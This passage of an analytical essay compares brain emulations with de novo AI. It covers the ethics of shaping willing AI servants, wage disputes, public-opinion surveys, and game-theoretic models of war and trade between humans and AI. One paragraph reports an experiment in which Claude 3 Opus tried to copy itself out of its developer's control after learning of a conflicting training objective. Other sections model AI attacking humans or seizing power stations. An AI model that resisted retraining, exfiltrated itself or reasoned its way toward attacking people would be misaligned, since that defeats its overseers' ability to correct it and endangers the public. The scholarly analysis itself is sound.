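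Defenders of willing servants reply that a mind that loves its work is not wronged by having to do it. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a machine, the Person-o-matic, that makes artificial people to order, and argues that it would be permissible to order people who want above all to serve. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that dives joyfully into the sun to collect data. They think creating such a mind for a trivial mission would be wrong because the mind would lack self-respect.

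Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could order Emma from the Person-o-matic. Her makers cannot write her values in at the start, so they have to form them through the long process that needs defending. Her consent would not justify that process, because she would have to give it before the process had made her willing, and she could not give informed consent to tests that work only if she is deceived. Her makers also could not compensate her with a pleasant life afterwards, because many of the versions they wronged no longer exist. Bradley and Saad compare such compensation to stealing from one person and giving a generous present to a stranger.

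All of this depends on whether such machines have interests. Caplan asks why mere simulations would be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put at least a 50 per cent probability on Emma being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to put less than 1 per cent on her having interests comparable to a human's. Even at 1 per cent, mistreating 10,000 copies of her would do as much expected harm as mistreating 100 people. Bradley and Saad are less sure about Antony, and his unfamiliar mind also makes it harder to know what would hurt him. A more human-like machine is more likely to be something people can wrong, but its makers would have a better idea of how to avoid wronging it.

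If these machines do have interests, a peaceful society of willing servants may rest on an earlier conflict. Nobody has subdued a machine that never wanted anything except to serve. But if engineers made it that way by overwriting versions that wanted something else, they forced those versions into subjection, and the peace that follows shows only that they succeeded. This would be obvious in Marta's case, because everyone knows what she wanted before the firm altered her. A trained AI's earlier motives may have lasted for an afternoon in a laboratory, and perhaps nobody noticed them.

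A designer could try to avoid the problem by building machines with no interests to violate. Bradley and Saad suggest that governments consider banning designs that combine the main indicators of consciousness with abilities that would make a misaligned machine dangerous. If researchers can agree on the indicators, de novo AI might comply with such a ban and still do most of the work Caplan has in mind for it. A capable emulation of a person almost certainly could not comply, because a faithful copy of a human brain would have most of the indicators.

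## Disputes among humans over wages, ownership and rights

A machine with no interests of its own could still cause conflict among humans. At the law firm, for example, the associates whom the de novo system replaces want their salaries, while the partners want to keep the savings. If people suspect that a machine does have interests, they will also disagree about what they owe it.

### Who loses when wages fall

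In 1994 Hanson argued that uploads would push human wages down and total wealth up. He defined wealth as the market value of everything that earns an income, including land, buildings, company shares and people's ability to work. An office block, for example, is worth more when its workers cost $2,000 a year. He reasoned that because total wealth would grow, it would be possible to make almost everyone better off.

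Whether a particular person gains depends on what she owns. For most people the main asset is their ability to work, which is the one that loses value. Let s be the share of her wealth that she holds in other assets, h the fraction of her labour's value that survives, and g the factor by which the other assets grow. Then:

wealth afterwards ÷ wealth before = (1 − s)h + sg

Suppose, purely for illustration, that human labour loses nine-tenths of its value and other assets grow fivefold.

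| Share of wealth outside her own labour | Wealth afterwards, for every 100 before |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 34.5 |
| 30% | 157 |
| 70% | 353 |

A worker breaks even if about 18 per cent of her wealth lies outside her labour. If those other assets grew a hundredfold, less than 1 per cent would be enough. Faster growth therefore leaves fewer people worse off, but somebody whose only wealth is her labour loses nine-tenths of it however fast the economy grows.

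Hanson thought most humans would gain if they held their wealth in similar proportions, owned part of the firms that lend to uploads, and so received much of the uploads' wages as loan repayments. They could stop working and still grow richer. He advised readers to prepare by investing in mutual funds and property, selling fractions of their future wages in exchange for other assets, or at least saving more. He also expected trouble, because tax laws encourage people to put most of their savings into one house, and people who could have spread their risks might not bother, then demand that politicians rescue them.

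Workers can sell their future wages only while buyers expect those wages to exist, so they would have to sell before most investors took emulation seriously. Ordinary insurance has a similar weakness, because a collapse in wages would hit all of an insurer's customers at once. A fire insurer can pay because few houses burn in any one year, but a wage insurer could pay only if it had already bought assets that gain value when wages collapse. People who spend everything they earn also have little to invest at any time.

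Owning assets also helps people only if they can keep them. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American blog post about Hanson's book, objects that uploads clever enough to run the economy would find a way to take all the humans' income, leaving them to live on welfare or die out. Other humans might take the owners' wealth first. Workers have often won concessions by threatening to strike, but a strike costs employers nothing if nobody needs the strikers' work. People whose work was no longer needed could still vote, and a majority that owned almost nothing might vote to confiscate the owners' shares. Owners who saw this coming might try to restrict the vote. Either step could lead to violence, even if every machine followed its instructions.

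### Whether it matters which machine takes the job

A human lawyer displaced by an emulation loses the same salary as one displaced by a de novo system. The emulation earns wages, though she may owe much of them to a lender, while a de novo system's owner receives everything it earns above its running costs. Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, which would leave hardly any reason to work. That prospect is reassuring only if everybody owns some of these AIs. He likewise advised anyone who expected AI to arrive before uploads to spread their assets.

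Once wages reach subsistence, even this difference becomes small. An employer who replaced the copied contract lawyer with a de novo system whose hardware cost the same would save only the $100 a year she earns above that cost. In both cases, most of the money goes to whoever supplies the hardware and energy, and most of the gains go to people who own land, companies and other assets that cheap labour makes more valuable. The division between human owners and human workers therefore looks much the same with either machine.

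The two technologies differ more in how easily a government could compensate the losers. If politicians had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and to give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. Wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but still faster than without uploads. He admitted in a footnote that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person. With a trillion copied workers, a tax of $50 a year on each would raise $50 trillion, or about $6,250 for each of eight billion humans. The copies would each lose half of their spare $100, and some of the money would go to homeowners.

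### The argument over who is poor

James Hughes, a bioethicist, called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. The two argued about it by email in 2006 and published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes said that most people would have little confidence of ending up better off, and that although he owned mutual funds, he felt that unaccountable elites controlled his future. He wanted a universal basic income and was willing to regulate uploads heavily to slow the change. Hanson answered that he had made a forecast, and had started with light regulation because that case is the simplest to analyse. He said he had no general objection to redistribution, but wanted to know who would pay whom.

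Who counts as poorest depends on who is counted and how. In money, the poorest would be uploads whom a policy prevents from ever existing. Among those who do exist, the poorest would be members of the most heavily copied clans, though those clans would be the richest if each were counted as a whole. Humans would have far higher incomes than uploads, but many might be poor relative to what a human body needs. When Hanson pressed Hughes to choose, Hughes replied, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you". He later conceded that it is a serious problem whether a clan is one very rich individual or a vast number of very poor ones.

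Hanson and Hughes disagreed most sharply about uploads who don't yet exist. Hanson was inclined to count them, since he thinks it is good to create lives worth living, while Hughes held that only existing people have rights and that limits on copying would make perfect sense. This disagreement affects how to judge Hanson's own tax. In his account, clans make copies until the wage falls to the least that any capable upload will accept. A tax raises that minimum, so after a while employers would pay most of it and order fewer copies. The tax would then take less from poor copies than his footnote implies, but it would prevent others from existing. Someone who agrees with Hughes would see little wrong with that, whereas Hanson would consider it a serious loss. If de novo AI has no interests, the dispute doesn't arise, because the machines that a tax kept from running would lose nothing.

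Unlike de novo AI, emulation also gives taxpayers a reason to refuse people help. Hanson thought that the high cost of keeping a human alive should count in favour of helping her, but much less if she declined to become an upload, who would be far cheaper to support. Hughes accepted similar reasoning about people who might one day refuse a cure for a disability, though he saw a political problem in treating everyone who stays biological as undeserving. The problem is worse if scanning destroys the brain, because someone who believes that the scan would kill her, and that the upload would be somebody else, would have to choose between dying and losing part of her benefits.

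Copying is also a problem for Hughes's basic income. If a city paid every mind $10,000 a year and a copy cost $2,000 a year to run, a clan would make $8,000 a year on each extra copy, and 100,000 new copies would cost the city a billion dollars a year. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that a universal safety net would need limits on digital reproduction almost immediately. The city could pay only humans, but emulations who remember qualifying for the money would call that discrimination. Excluding de novo AI would be easier, at least while few people regard it as a person.

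Bostrom and Shulman are more hopeful about the size of the payments. They imagine giving 99.99 per cent of all resources to digital minds that benefit from them far more than humans do, and 0.01 per cent to humans. They suggest that if digital minds make the economy large enough, humans might find this at least 90 per cent as good as having everything. But a small share of a huge economy prevents conflict among humans only if most of them get some of it. Bostrom and Shulman want everyone to have at least a very good life. They also see a plausible, though weaker, case that existing humans should control a significant fraction of all wealth, such as 10 per cent, and that it should be broadly distributed.

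### Enforcing limits and bans

A minimum wage, or any other law that makes machine labour more expensive, gives employers a reason to hide that labour. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson imagined an upload, John Smith, whose new business needs 10,000 workers. Each worker's hardware costs $1 a year, but the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost John $1 million a year. Secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding them, and the copies are unlikely to report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to examine every computer in the world that could run an upload efficiently. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than about ten times their unregulated level.

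Hughes agreed that the rules would have to be global but did not think they were hopeless. He said he broke the speed limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years, but that satellite trackers in cars could make enforcement almost free. Voters would then have to decide whether they wanted the limit. Better monitoring might make labour law for uploads similarly cheap to enforce. De novo AI needs no minimum wage, but a tax on each copy would also tempt employers to hide copies.

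A ban would make breaking it even more profitable. Hanson expected that without a world government some country would develop uploads anyway, and that even under a world government people might make and copy them secretly. The Scientific American post presents a case for holding back the research that leads to uploading until people understand the risks better. But it argues that the near-term benefits of neuroscience and imaging will probably outweigh the risks, because both help doctors treat patients and imaging also helps to find landmines.

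Bans could also turn a quarrel about wages into one between states. A country that allowed copying while others forbade it might soon be much richer than they were, and perhaps better armed. The others could allow copying too, accept falling behind or try to force it to stop. The same holds for a ban on de novo AI. A ban on emulation would be easier to enforce at first, because nobody can make the first emulation without scanning a human brain, which currently takes a specialised laboratory. But once a good scan had leaked, anyone with enough hardware could run it.

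### Who would speak for the machines

If an emulated woman petitioned for the rights she held before she was copied, colleagues could testify that she is the person they know, and her daughter might campaign for her. A de novo system would have no family to campaign for it, and people could attribute an equally good petition to its training data.

Relatives would not always help an upload. If a court ruled that Marta had died in the scan, her daughter would inherit the flat, so the daughter's affection and financial interest could conflict. Employers would probably prefer the law to treat Marta's copies as software. Human lawyers who compete with the copies might support paid holidays and a limit on working hours for them, because these make copied labour more expensive, but oppose giving them votes. Hughes proposed a similar limit, which would require uploads to spend at least 30 per cent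 of their computing time on themselves. This would protect both uploads and human wages, so the friends of uploads and their rivals could both vote for it.

Even people who like the idea of uploading disagree about rights. Two of them commented on the Hanson and Hughes debate when it appeared. The science fiction writer David Brin was willing to discuss rights for simulated people only after "myriad cyber slaves" had helped to save the Earth and feed every real child. Giulio Prisco, who hoped to be uploaded, feared waking up as a slave in a data-processing farm and wanted laws and technology to prevent it. He also expected people to mix biological, copied and artificial parts in one mind, so he doubted that society would divide neatly into humans and uploads. A law that gave rights to only one group would then be very hard to apply.

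People would also argue over whether emulations are conscious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be, and that an AI with a very different design could be too. The Scientific American post expresses less certainty about emulations and calls the replacement of humans by unconscious uploads the biggest risk. Under Bostrom and Shulman's principles, two minds with the same abilities and the same experience have equal moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A de novo AI whose inner life matched Marta's would therefore deserve as much consideration as her copy, but far fewer people would demand it on the AI's behalf. Bostrom and Shulman still allow the law to treat equal minds differently for practical reasons, for instance by limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

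### What Americans say about machines they have not met

In late 2021, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,232 Americans on their attitudes to AI (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). About 75 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 82 per cent that they should be protected from people who would deliberately cause them pain. About 59 per cent supported developing welfare standards for them, but only 37 per cent favoured legal rights, and 80 per cent thought that AIs should be subservient to humans.

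With majorities that large, many of the same people must have favoured both respect and subservience. Many people take a similar position on farm animals, which the law protects from cruelty but allows others to own. Such a law might suit a willing servant well. It would protect Marta's copy from torture, but she couldn't resign, and she probably wouldn't accept that without protest.

Respondents gave emulations some special consideration. In the same survey, Pauketat and colleagues found an average moral concern of 3.33 for exact digital copies of human brains, against 2.46 for characters in video games. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) questioned another 1,169 American adults in April and May 2023 for the next wave, reported under the same title. In that wave, moral concern for brain copies differed statistically reliably from concern for every other type of AI listed. But when respondents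 rated how connected each type was to humans, brain copies did not differ reliably from language algorithms, personal assistants or even video game characters. The type of AI explained roughly 5 per cent of the variation in moral concern and less than 1 per cent of the variation in connectedness. The argument about relatives and colleagues depends on people seeing a copied brain as one of their own. If they did, the gap in these ratings should have been much larger.

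Yet the question may have left out what matters most, which is whether the respondent knows the person who was copied. "An exact digital copy of a human brain" is nobody in particular, much like Emma. A daughter who hears her mother's voice and shares memories with her is judging something different, and so is a client whom Marta has represented for years. The surveys are better evidence of how strangers would first react to the idea of emulations than of how people would treat a copy of someone they know.

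Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66 per cent support among 1,099 people recruited by the polling firm Ipsos in late 2024. Such a ban would also cover emulations, if they are conscious. All such figures call for caution, however, because results can vary with how participants are recruited. In the same two months, only 57 per cent of 1,510 people surveyed through Prolific, a website academics often use to find volunteers, supported the ban. The two samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the survey's items. The Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, but these differences explained little of the gap. Experiments that rely on such volunteers may therefore give a misleading picture of what the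 wider public thinks.

The questions about rights also define the AIs as sentient, which is the point people would fight over. When Pauketat and colleagues asked the Ipsos sample whether sentient AIs already exist, 17 per cent said yes, 45 per cent said no and 38 per cent were unsure. When asked whether sentient AI is even possible, 35 per cent said yes, 25 per cent said no and 40 per cent were unsure. A government that promised rights to all sentient machines would still have to decide which machines qualified, and the public is divided on whether any do.

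It is less clear which groups would take which side. Pauketat and colleagues report that in the 2021 survey, a vegan diet and exposure to stories about AI were especially good predictors of moral concern for AI, and that age and gender also predicted it consistently. Political orientation predicted only some of the answers, so the issue did not yet follow party lines closely. Hanson's scenario could offend both the left and the right. Hughes attacked it from the left over wages and inequality, while Hanson himself expected the right to object that it threatens human dignity and that its population would have almost no children.

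Trust may matter as much as political party. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that people's trust in government, AI companies and AI systems, and how risky they think AI is, predict their support for measures ranging from a slowdown to a ban on sentient AI. This fits Hughes's complaint that a promise of shared wealth means little to people who don't trust whoever makes it.

Fear of machines may also reduce sympathy for them. In 2021 people who favoured more caution about AI tended to show less concern for future sentient AIs. By 2023 Americans felt more threatened by AI, and support for protecting its welfare had fallen, though Pauketat and colleagues note that the drop was small enough to be chance. The later comparison of samples suggests the opposite, because the Ipsos group expressed both more moral concern for AI and more worry about its risks than the Prolific group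 did. Apparently people can want to ban a machine and still want to protect it from cruelty if somebody builds it. None of these surveys shows which wish would be stronger in someone who had just lost her job to a copy of Marta.

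## Law, property and social mixing as ways to keep the peace

Most societies contain groups that could seize power if their members acted together, but few ever try. In his 1994 article on uploads, Hanson imagined short people rising up one night to kill everyone tall. He argued that such revolts are rare because a short person who joined in would have to wonder whether blond people, perhaps including her, might be next, and because she has tall friends. He thought an uprising by uploads could be about as unlikely as one by our children, who could in principle refuse to repay their student loans or fund their parents' pensions.

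Violence is more common between groups that live apart. Hanson's examples are wars between neighbouring nations, revolts by ethnic minorities and slave rebellions. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He advised against banishing them to space, the sea or the attic, and against treating them as property. In a footnote, he extends the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt, so the advice does not depend on whether a mind is copied or designed.

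He also warned against especially heavy taxes on uploads. That is in some tension with his proposal to tax them for the benefit of humans, since even a small tax might be heavy for a copy with little money.

The evidence mostly supports the idea that trade promotes peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the Indian pattern, since traders may have preferred cities that were already peaceful. Yet heavy trade did not stop Britain and Germany from going to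 war with each other in 1914.

Living side by side is a weaker protection. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda spoke the same language, lived in the same villages and often married one another. Yet in the genocide that began in April 1994, Hutu extremists and their followers killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. Many of the killers knew their victims, and identity cards that stated each person's ethnic group helped them choose whom to kill. Mixing had not removed the distinction between the groups, and once the authorities encouraged Hutu to murder Tutsi, few of the killers had reason to fear that they would be next.

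Hanson's argument therefore depends on people belonging to many overlapping groups, none of which is the obvious one to attack. Short people, for example, would be hard to single out because nobody keeps a register of them. It is much easier to establish whether somebody has a biological body, so friendships between humans and emulations might not be enough to keep the peace.

### Friends at a thousand times human speed

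Such friendships would also be hard to keep up. For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-hour dinner with a human would feel like six weeks. She could slow down for the dinner, but then her fast colleagues would be without her for what felt to them like six weeks. If she did this weekly, she would live through about 19 years between dinners.

Early uploads might live at human speed, but Hanson thought communities with a faster standard speed would become more economical as uploads multiplied. He imagined uploads about 7 millimetres tall who moved about 260 times faster than people, with billions of them in a single high-rise. To feel at home, many might live among tiny trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rose and set 260 times a day. That is close to the separate society he warned against, and uploads would have good economic reasons to move there even if nobody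 banished them.

A clan could keep some copies at human speed to work and live among humans, though its fast members might soon have little in common with them. De novo AI that ran as fast would have the same difficulty.

Humans and fast machines could still lend to one another, own shares in the same firms and settle disputes under the same rules. This may be the more durable part of Hanson's advice. They could hardly share courtrooms, though, because a year-long case in a human court would feel like a thousand years to a fast emulation, so emulations would want their own courts. Both sets of courts could apply the same property law, and a human could hire a fast lawyer to represent her in the emulations' courts.

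### Law before values

Hanson came to think that shared law matters more than shared values. He compares humans in a machine society to someone choosing a country to retire to. She would look for friends, low prices and little theft, and would hardly care about the locals' answers to a values survey. It would also be unwise for her to choose a country because its people were short and stupid, just to feel superior. He argues that while humans still work, they should want capable, law-abiding machines, because those make the best partners. Once humans have little to sell, they mainly need machines to respect their savings.

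Conduct is also easier to check than values. A tenant can tell whether a machine landlord has kept to the lease more easily than whether it wishes her well, especially if it is much cleverer than she is.

Hanson's other condition is that machines use the same law among themselves. Machines could abolish a special court that protected only human property and lose nothing. But if the same rules protected a pensioner's shares and every machine's shares, machines that wanted to rob her would have to weaken their own protection or agree to treat her as an exception.

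Hanson developed this view partly in his exchange with David Chalmers. Chalmers's ideal was a machine that could be proven to always keep certain benign values, as would every machine it went on to build. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answered that even attempting this would require strict control over all later generations. He preferred strong enforcement of retirement and inheritance contracts. Older generations could save for their old age and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. If courts enforced such contracts consistently for everyone, descendants would hesitate to break them, because other contracts might then fail too. Hanson accepted Chalmers's point that this would not work in every scenario.

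People have long experience with pensions and wills but have never proved what a capable machine's descendants will value. But law protects only what somebody owns, and machines could legally change it. One reader of Hanson's post imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it. The reader also suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out humans' savings, which could happen without anyone breaking a contract. Machines that cared about humans would do neither, so their values still matter where the law doesn't protect humans.

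### Why the strong might obey

Law can protect humans from far stronger machines if society contains many strong parties and most of them commit to siding with the victim of any attack by a smaller group. A robber then has to face all the others, and the weak are safe as long as nobody can assemble a majority, measured by power, that agrees to abandon them. If there were only one powerful machine and one human, the machine would rob her as soon as her property was worth more than what it would lose by taking it, including whatever she might have produced.

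Assembling a coalition stronger than everyone else is risky, because anyone the plotter approaches might report the plot. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. In a society of 1,000 equally powerful clans, a plotter needs 500 others, and the chance that none of them reports the plot is below 1 per cent. If five AI systems hold equal power, a plotter needs only two others, and the chance that neither reports the plot is 98 per cent. The number of independent strong parties may therefore matter more to humans than how strong each one is. However, a party stronger than all the rest combined needs no allies, and no law can restrain it.

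On this calculation, Hanson's thousand clans would be safer company than a handful of AI systems, however human or alien their minds.

Robbing a minority also endangers the robbers. If six of ten equally powerful groups combine to rob the other four, four of those six can then rob the other two, three of those four can rob the fourth, and two of those three can rob the third. Only two groups keep their property. A group in the first six that can't predict which two these will be has a one-in-three chance of being among them, so it has a good reason not to start robbing.

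This is the same fear the blond person had, and it disappears if everyone sees the victims as a special case. Humans would be safer among many kinds of machine and many mixtures of human and machine, because nobody could then say where an exception for humans should end. A separate legal code for machines would make the boundary obvious. Emulations blur it more than de novo AI does. For example, if Marta's copy agreed to let machines rob anyone with a biological body, they could rob her own daughter.

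Compassion may prevent some of the harm that people credit law with preventing. Most people would refuse to rob the elderly even if they could do it safely, so the safety of the elderly is weak evidence of the strength of law. The treatment of unpopular groups, such as criminals and hated minorities, is a better test. These groups often suffer badly, though probably less than they would without any law. If compassion matters a great deal, emulations may have an advantage, because they would inherit it with the rest of the brain, while de novo AI would have it only if its training happened to produce it.

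### Attack, ignore or trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask how humans and AI would behave if each rationally pursued its own goals under a given set of laws, so their argument does not rely on compassion. They consider an AI that can plan, has goals somewhat different from its owner's, and could either win or lose a war against humans. Under present law, this AI is property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it. The AI has equally good reason to resist, and because governments would help the owner, it has to prepare to fight them too.

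*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes some evidence for this kind of resistance, from an experiment with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy itself out of the company's control 35 to 80 per cent of the time when it had the opportunity and had learned of a new training objective that conflicted with its values. Without that information, it did so 0.5 per cent of the time. Sekatskaya concludes that people should offer AI a social contract that benefits both sides, since threats teach it to deceive.

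In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disable it permanently. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

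One remedy is to forbid humans to delete the AI but still let them put it to work. In effect, this is what the many Americans who wanted AI to be both protected and subservient were asking for. In Salib and Goldstein's example, humans then get 3,500 from an obedient AI and leave it 1,500. It prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. But the arrangement is fragile. Let V be what humans would gain from an unopposed attack, and t the part of it that they leave to the AI. Peace requires:

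t > 1,000 and V − t > 3,000

V must therefore be more than 4,000. When Salib and Goldstein lower V from 5,000 to 3,999, no concession satisfies both sides. Even when a concession does satisfy both sides, humans lose whatever the AI gains from it, so they always have a reason to take it back.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, whoever performed first would risk getting nothing, because the other side would get a payoff of 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping its word. Court-awarded damages cut the payoff from cheating to 2, so both sides perform and get 3 each. Property rights stop the AI's owner from seizing what it earns. The right to sue makes it costly for customers to demand a better deal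 by threatening to destroy the AI.

The two sides could not simply sign a contract not to make war, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. Small contracts are enforceable, and they can be repeated. A successful attack yields 5,000 once and ends all trade, while each exchange yields 3:

1,667 × 3 = 5,001

After 1,667 exchanges, trade has earned each side more than a successful attack would have. At one exchange a day, this would take about four and a half years.

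The numbers are only illustrative, but they count distant gains the same as immediate ones, which matters. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. That holds only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth a fraction d less than the one before it, all future trade is worth 3 ÷ d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06 per cent. A chance that the other side will attack before the next exchange has much the same effect. If exchanges are daily, 0.06 per cent comes to about 20 per cent a year, and a side that thought an attack more likely than that would do better to strike first. On these numbers, if both sides believed Caplan's figure of 40 per cent a year, they could start the war he predicts.

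Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, neither side wants to be the one still trading when the other attacks. If trade is worth T in total, and each side believes with probability q that the other will trade, then trading is the better choice when:

q > 1,000 ÷ (T − 4,000)

At T = 5,001, each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will cooperate. This threshold falls to 50 per cent at 6,000 and 10 per cent at 14,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights early, before AI is dangerous. Humans would then be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which is more convincing than a statement of good intentions.

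The model treats all humans as one player and all AI as another, which is the division Hanson wanted to avoid. The proposed rights might weaken this division. Humans and machines would soon have debtors, business partners and opponents in court in both groups, and a human whose largest customer was an AI might not support an attack on it. The model omits these ties, so it may understate what the rights would achieve.

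### What humans would have to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. If it is short of energy, this argument for trade fails, because humans need energy too. Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take the power stations and let humans starve.

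Copying weakens the hopeful case because it can push wages far below what a human needs to live on. In the accountant's example, some trade would still be worthwhile, but her fee might not be enough to live on. A shortage of chips might keep copies expensive for a while. After that, humans would live on their investments, as Hanson's pensioner does. The machines would no longer need human labour, so humans would be protected only by the machines' need for a common law.

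### Bargains with a growing power

Peaceful bargains are hardest to keep when one side expects to become much stronger. Salib and Goldstein start with a case of stable power, in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of everything and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting would then get each side 40 per cent on average, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

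Now suppose that humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, but everyone expects this to fall to 10 per cent. Fighting today would get humans 64 per cent of everything on average, and the machines 16 per cent. If humans wait, the machines will be able to get 72 per cent by fighting, so humans cannot expect to keep more than 28 per cent. Both sides would do better than they would by fighting today if the machines could commit to leaving humans 70 per cent for ever and taking 30 per cent themselves. But once the machines are stronger, they could get more by breaking that commitment. Humans who foresee this have a reason to attack at once.

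This is a commitment problem, which the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell analysed as a cause of wars between states. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) draws on their work and finds that such a war can be averted only if fighting would harm the declining side enough. In the example, if humans cared only about the long run, war would have to destroy more than about 41 per cent of everything before waiting could be the better choice for them. The paper also notes that barriers to trade may weaken a declining power's reason to attack, because they leave less to divide. That is a problem for a proposal to keep the peace by making both sides richer through trade.

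Trade makes peace more valuable because both sides gain from it, but Salib and Goldstein seem too quick to conclude that it avoids the problem. A machine that could win easily and needed nothing from humans would no longer have a reason to trade, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain it. They also say that cooperation requires an open-ended number of exchanges. If everyone knew that the machines would attack after the ten-thousandth exchange, humans would attack just before it. The machines would anticipate this and attack earlier still, and the same reasoning leads back to the first exchange.

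They would therefore deny AI some rights that people have, including rights to improve itself, to reproduce freely and to keep its affairs private. They also suggest that humans could keep the means to cripple the production of advanced chips, which might hurt AI far more than humans. Both measures would be harder to use against emulations. Marta's copy remembers having privacy, which a de novo AI may never have wanted. Emulations would run on computer hardware, so humans who threatened to cut off the chip supply could be threatening their own relatives.

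The side that is growing stronger may not need to remove every doubt its rivals have. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI gave it a decisive advantage over them. It concludes that this would be very difficult if the rivals were confident that the United States would gain the advantage and use it to trample them. If they were uncertain, reassurance might keep them from becoming afraid enough to start a preventive war. Machines might reassure humans in the same way, if humans had some reason to believe them.

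### Whose promises to believe

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes two ways to make a promise credible. One is to change the incentives, for example by adding a penalty for breaking it. The other is to remove the option of breaking it, as a general does when he burns his boats so that his army cannot retreat. Changing incentives seems better suited to emulations, and removing options may prove better suited to de novo AI.

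Marta's copy has a name, a professional record and a daughter, and she would be ashamed to be caught cheating. A court could fine her clan, and clients could stop hiring its members. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan observed that reputation often matters more than courts in everyday trade, because most purchases are worth far less than a lawsuit would cost. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and that a complex economy also needs courts. He also pointed out that an AI company could currently empty its AI's digital wallet without breaking any law.

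Marta's reputation might not secure a promise for long. A promise that lasts 25 calendar years would have to bind a fast emulation for 25,000 subjective years, several times the length of recorded history. Her clan could keep making new workers from the version of her that made the promise, but it would have to keep choosing to. Hanson also warned in 1994 that uploads might need new ways to trust one another, because they might control their facial expressions too well for their lies to show.

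De novo AI has less to lose from disgrace, but its designers could try to make it incapable of breaking a promise and then let the other side inspect it. Inspectors cannot yet check this reliably, because a trained model contains no written rule about keeping promises for them to look up. Sekatskaya describes research that decodes part of what happens inside a model, including signs that the model had recognised a test as fictional before it wrote anything. Such methods may help catch a machine that is lying now, but they cannot show what it will want once it has learned more and become stronger. Inspectors could at least confirm that a machine is still running the version that passed its tests, but they could do the same for an emulation.

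Humans also have to make believable promises, and a parliament that grants rights to machines can repeal them a year later. Emulations would have more reason than de novo AI to trust parliament's promises. Confiscating emulations' property would mean taking it from voters' parents and friends, and voters who hoped to become emulations would be giving up their own future rights by supporting it. A de novo AI would have few such allies, so it might reasonably doubt that humans would honour its contracts once they no longer needed what it sold.

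## How the order and speed of arrival change the risk

A society that builds either emulations or de novo AI may well go on to build the other, so comparing them also means comparing the orders in which they could arrive. The order might affect whether a de novo AI could trust a parliament's promises. If emulations had arrived first and won seats, some members would also run on computers and might want precedents that protected other minds that did. An AI that arrived first would have to bargain with humans alone.

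### One dangerous step or two

Bostrom thought that starting with emulations would probably make the first transition less risky, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). But society might then face a second transition, to de novo AI, and he found it unclear whether the two together would be safer than one.

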